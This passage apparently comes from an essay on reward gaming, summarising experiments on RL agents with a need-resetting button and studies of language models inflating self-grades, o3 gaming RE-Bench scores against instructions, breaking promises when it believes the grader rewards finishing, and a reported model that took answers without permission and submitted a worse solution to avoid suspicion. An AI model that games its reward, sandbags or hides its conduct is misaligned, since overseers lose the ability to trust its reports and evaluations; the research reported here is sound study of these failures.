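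Each agent also has three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that start at 0.5 and grow a little at every step. Seeing a new view relieves the first, picking up the key relieves the second, and opening the door relieves the third. Metoyer combines them into one number:

drive = explore² + grasp² + open²

At the start, the drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. After each step, the agent receives the fall in its drive as an extra reward. If it picked up the key immediately, its need to grasp would fall from 0.5 to 0 and its drive from 0.75 to 0.5, so it would receive an extra reward of 0.25. If its needs grow faster than it relieves them, this reward is negative.

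The total can never exceed 0.75. Call the drive at the start D₀, after one step D₁, and so on to the end of the game, Dₙ. The rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

because everything in between cancels. D₀ is 0.75, and Dₙ can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. If later rewards count for less, each drive in between counts for slightly more when it is subtracted than when it is added, so the total can only be smaller.

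Metoyer then gave some agents a way to cheat. One of their seven actions, which normally does nothing, now reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earns the full reward of 0.75, and later uses earn only as much as the needs have grown back. An agent that never wins therefore gets at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. Metoyer calculated that resetting them once or twice *and* winning earns at least 1.46 on all 200 sample layouts of each game, so the best plan is to game the signal a little and still win.

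Most of the agents with the button failed anyway. They learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the button that started from the same random numbers. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in none of 20 runs, though Metoyer had predicted 6 successes, while agents without the button succeeded in all 20.

These agents acted almost at random and, unlike Olds's rats, did not press the button constantly. In DoorKey, they typically pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14% by pure chance. They usually picked up the key, seldom opened the door, and wandered around until time was nearly up. Yet their needs stayed low, and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum satisfaction reward. Their total reward was less than half of what the best winning plan would have produced.

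Metoyer's untested explanation is that random behaviour already met the agents' needs too well. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full game of DoorKey, which may be enough to keep its needs low. Because it rarely reaches the goal, the frequent small rewards for pressing affect its learning more than the large reward for winning. Consistent with this, all but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, usually early on, but few of those that failed had ever learned to do it reliably. The objective favoured winning throughout, so the fault was in how the agents learned.

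The satisfaction signal itself was useful. With one set of training settings, agents with needs but no button solved DoorKey in all 20 runs, and agents with no needs at all solved it in 11. Agents with needs and the button solved it in one. A small charge for each press fixed this:

| Cost per press | DoorKey runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

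Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified version of the game, a perfect planner would stop pressing once the penalty for pressing passed about 0.011. The agents' behaviour changed at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, 7 of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per game, but they all learned to win.

The official in the earlier budget example used a lever only if it cost less than improving people's lives. By that reasoning, Metoyer's agents should have left the button alone, since winning was worth more than anything they could do with it. We can therefore underestimate the risk of gaming if we assume that someone weighs the options. A hospital, for example, can slowly drift towards whatever raises its ratings without anyone making that comparison.

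Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of the main experiments, and 9 of the 23 were not supported. One was that most agents would still fail at a price of 0.1. Another was that agents in KeyCorridor would game the signal in a different way, by dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve their need to grasp. When needs grew quickly, as many as 18 of 20 agents did this in DoorKey, even though winning would have been worth more, but the agents in KeyCorridor soon stopped.

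The experiment has other limits. Metoyer used two simple games and one learning algorithm, and did not test whether settings that encourage less random behaviour would prevent the failure. The calculation that winning earned more reward came after the experiments. Few people always have a button within reach that gives them satisfaction without effort.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied models that, unlike Metoyer's agents, had no better option than gaming their reward. They prove that gaming always earns more reward than honest work if a model sets its own reward between 0 and 1 and honest grading would earn it at most 0.2, because giving itself a 1 then gains at least 0.8.

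Researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself, but an outside score determined the reward. In a third, it received the outside score as its reward and did not grade itself.

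On the summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon gave itself about 0.95, while its outside score stayed at about 0.05. The version that did not grade itself scored about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades on summaries were about 0.55 too high even when they did not affect the reward. A model can also inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did when it got 75% of its arithmetic right.

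When grades counted as rewards, the largest gap between grade and outside score was about 0.92 on the summaries, compared with about 0.20 on the film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more when a task is ambiguous. That would be a problem for life satisfaction, which has no correct answer to check a rating against. But the gap may have been larger on the summaries simply because there was more room to inflate the grades. A grade can't go above 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't exaggerate by more than 0.2.

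The experiment also can't distinguish a model that can no longer judge how good its summaries are from one that just outputs a high number. People can likewise write down a 10 without believing it, and the awareness claim applies only to people who believe the score they give.

### Models that know what people want

More capable models sometimes game a score even when there are clear signs that people don't want them to. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's model o3 often did this on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week course project that tried to repeat this finding on a small scale. Another language model classified all ten of o3's runs on one task as gaming the score. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but adding a "more situational instruction" reduced the number to three.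 *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports that, of five models compared, o3 gamed its tests by far the most, often when instructed not to.

These tests suggest that o3's problem was not just a lack of information about what people wanted. But they don't show what it was pursuing instead. It might have misread the instructions, or fallen back on a habit from training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because graders usually reward what developers want, so a model that cares about what its grader rewards will behave the same way as one that cares about what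 developers want.

The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because a model might then have recognised the test and done what the testers seemed to want. To check the method, they first applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right one.

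They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were versions of o3 from different stages of a training run with no safety training.

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

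The late version followed the grader much more closely. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so anyone who tested it only in that situation would have thought it trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues also found that training another model to cheat on tests made it more sensitive to its grader's preferences on other tasks. The average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

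Safety training may have changed this in the version of o3 that the public used. In a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter suggests that safety training can undo a model's drive towards reward, or at least mask it. The reply is that nobody knows how much is undone and how much is masked, but the drive is "definitely not completely undone".

The late version sometimes broke its promise even though its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict, which bears on the awareness claim. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case that Anthropic reported, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The models' written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences their behavior. But if it is roughly accurate, these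 models could tell that they were getting approval in a way people would object to, and they continued anyway.

This is what we would expect if they were pursuing approval. Learning that a high score is undeserved matters only to someone who wanted to deserve it. The awareness claim therefore assumes that people want their lives to go well, not just to think so. Most of Rowland's participants chose the real life when both lives were equally happy, which suggests that the assumption is usually true. It is less likely to hold for someone who takes a satisfaction pill because they are tired of worrying about whether their life is going well.
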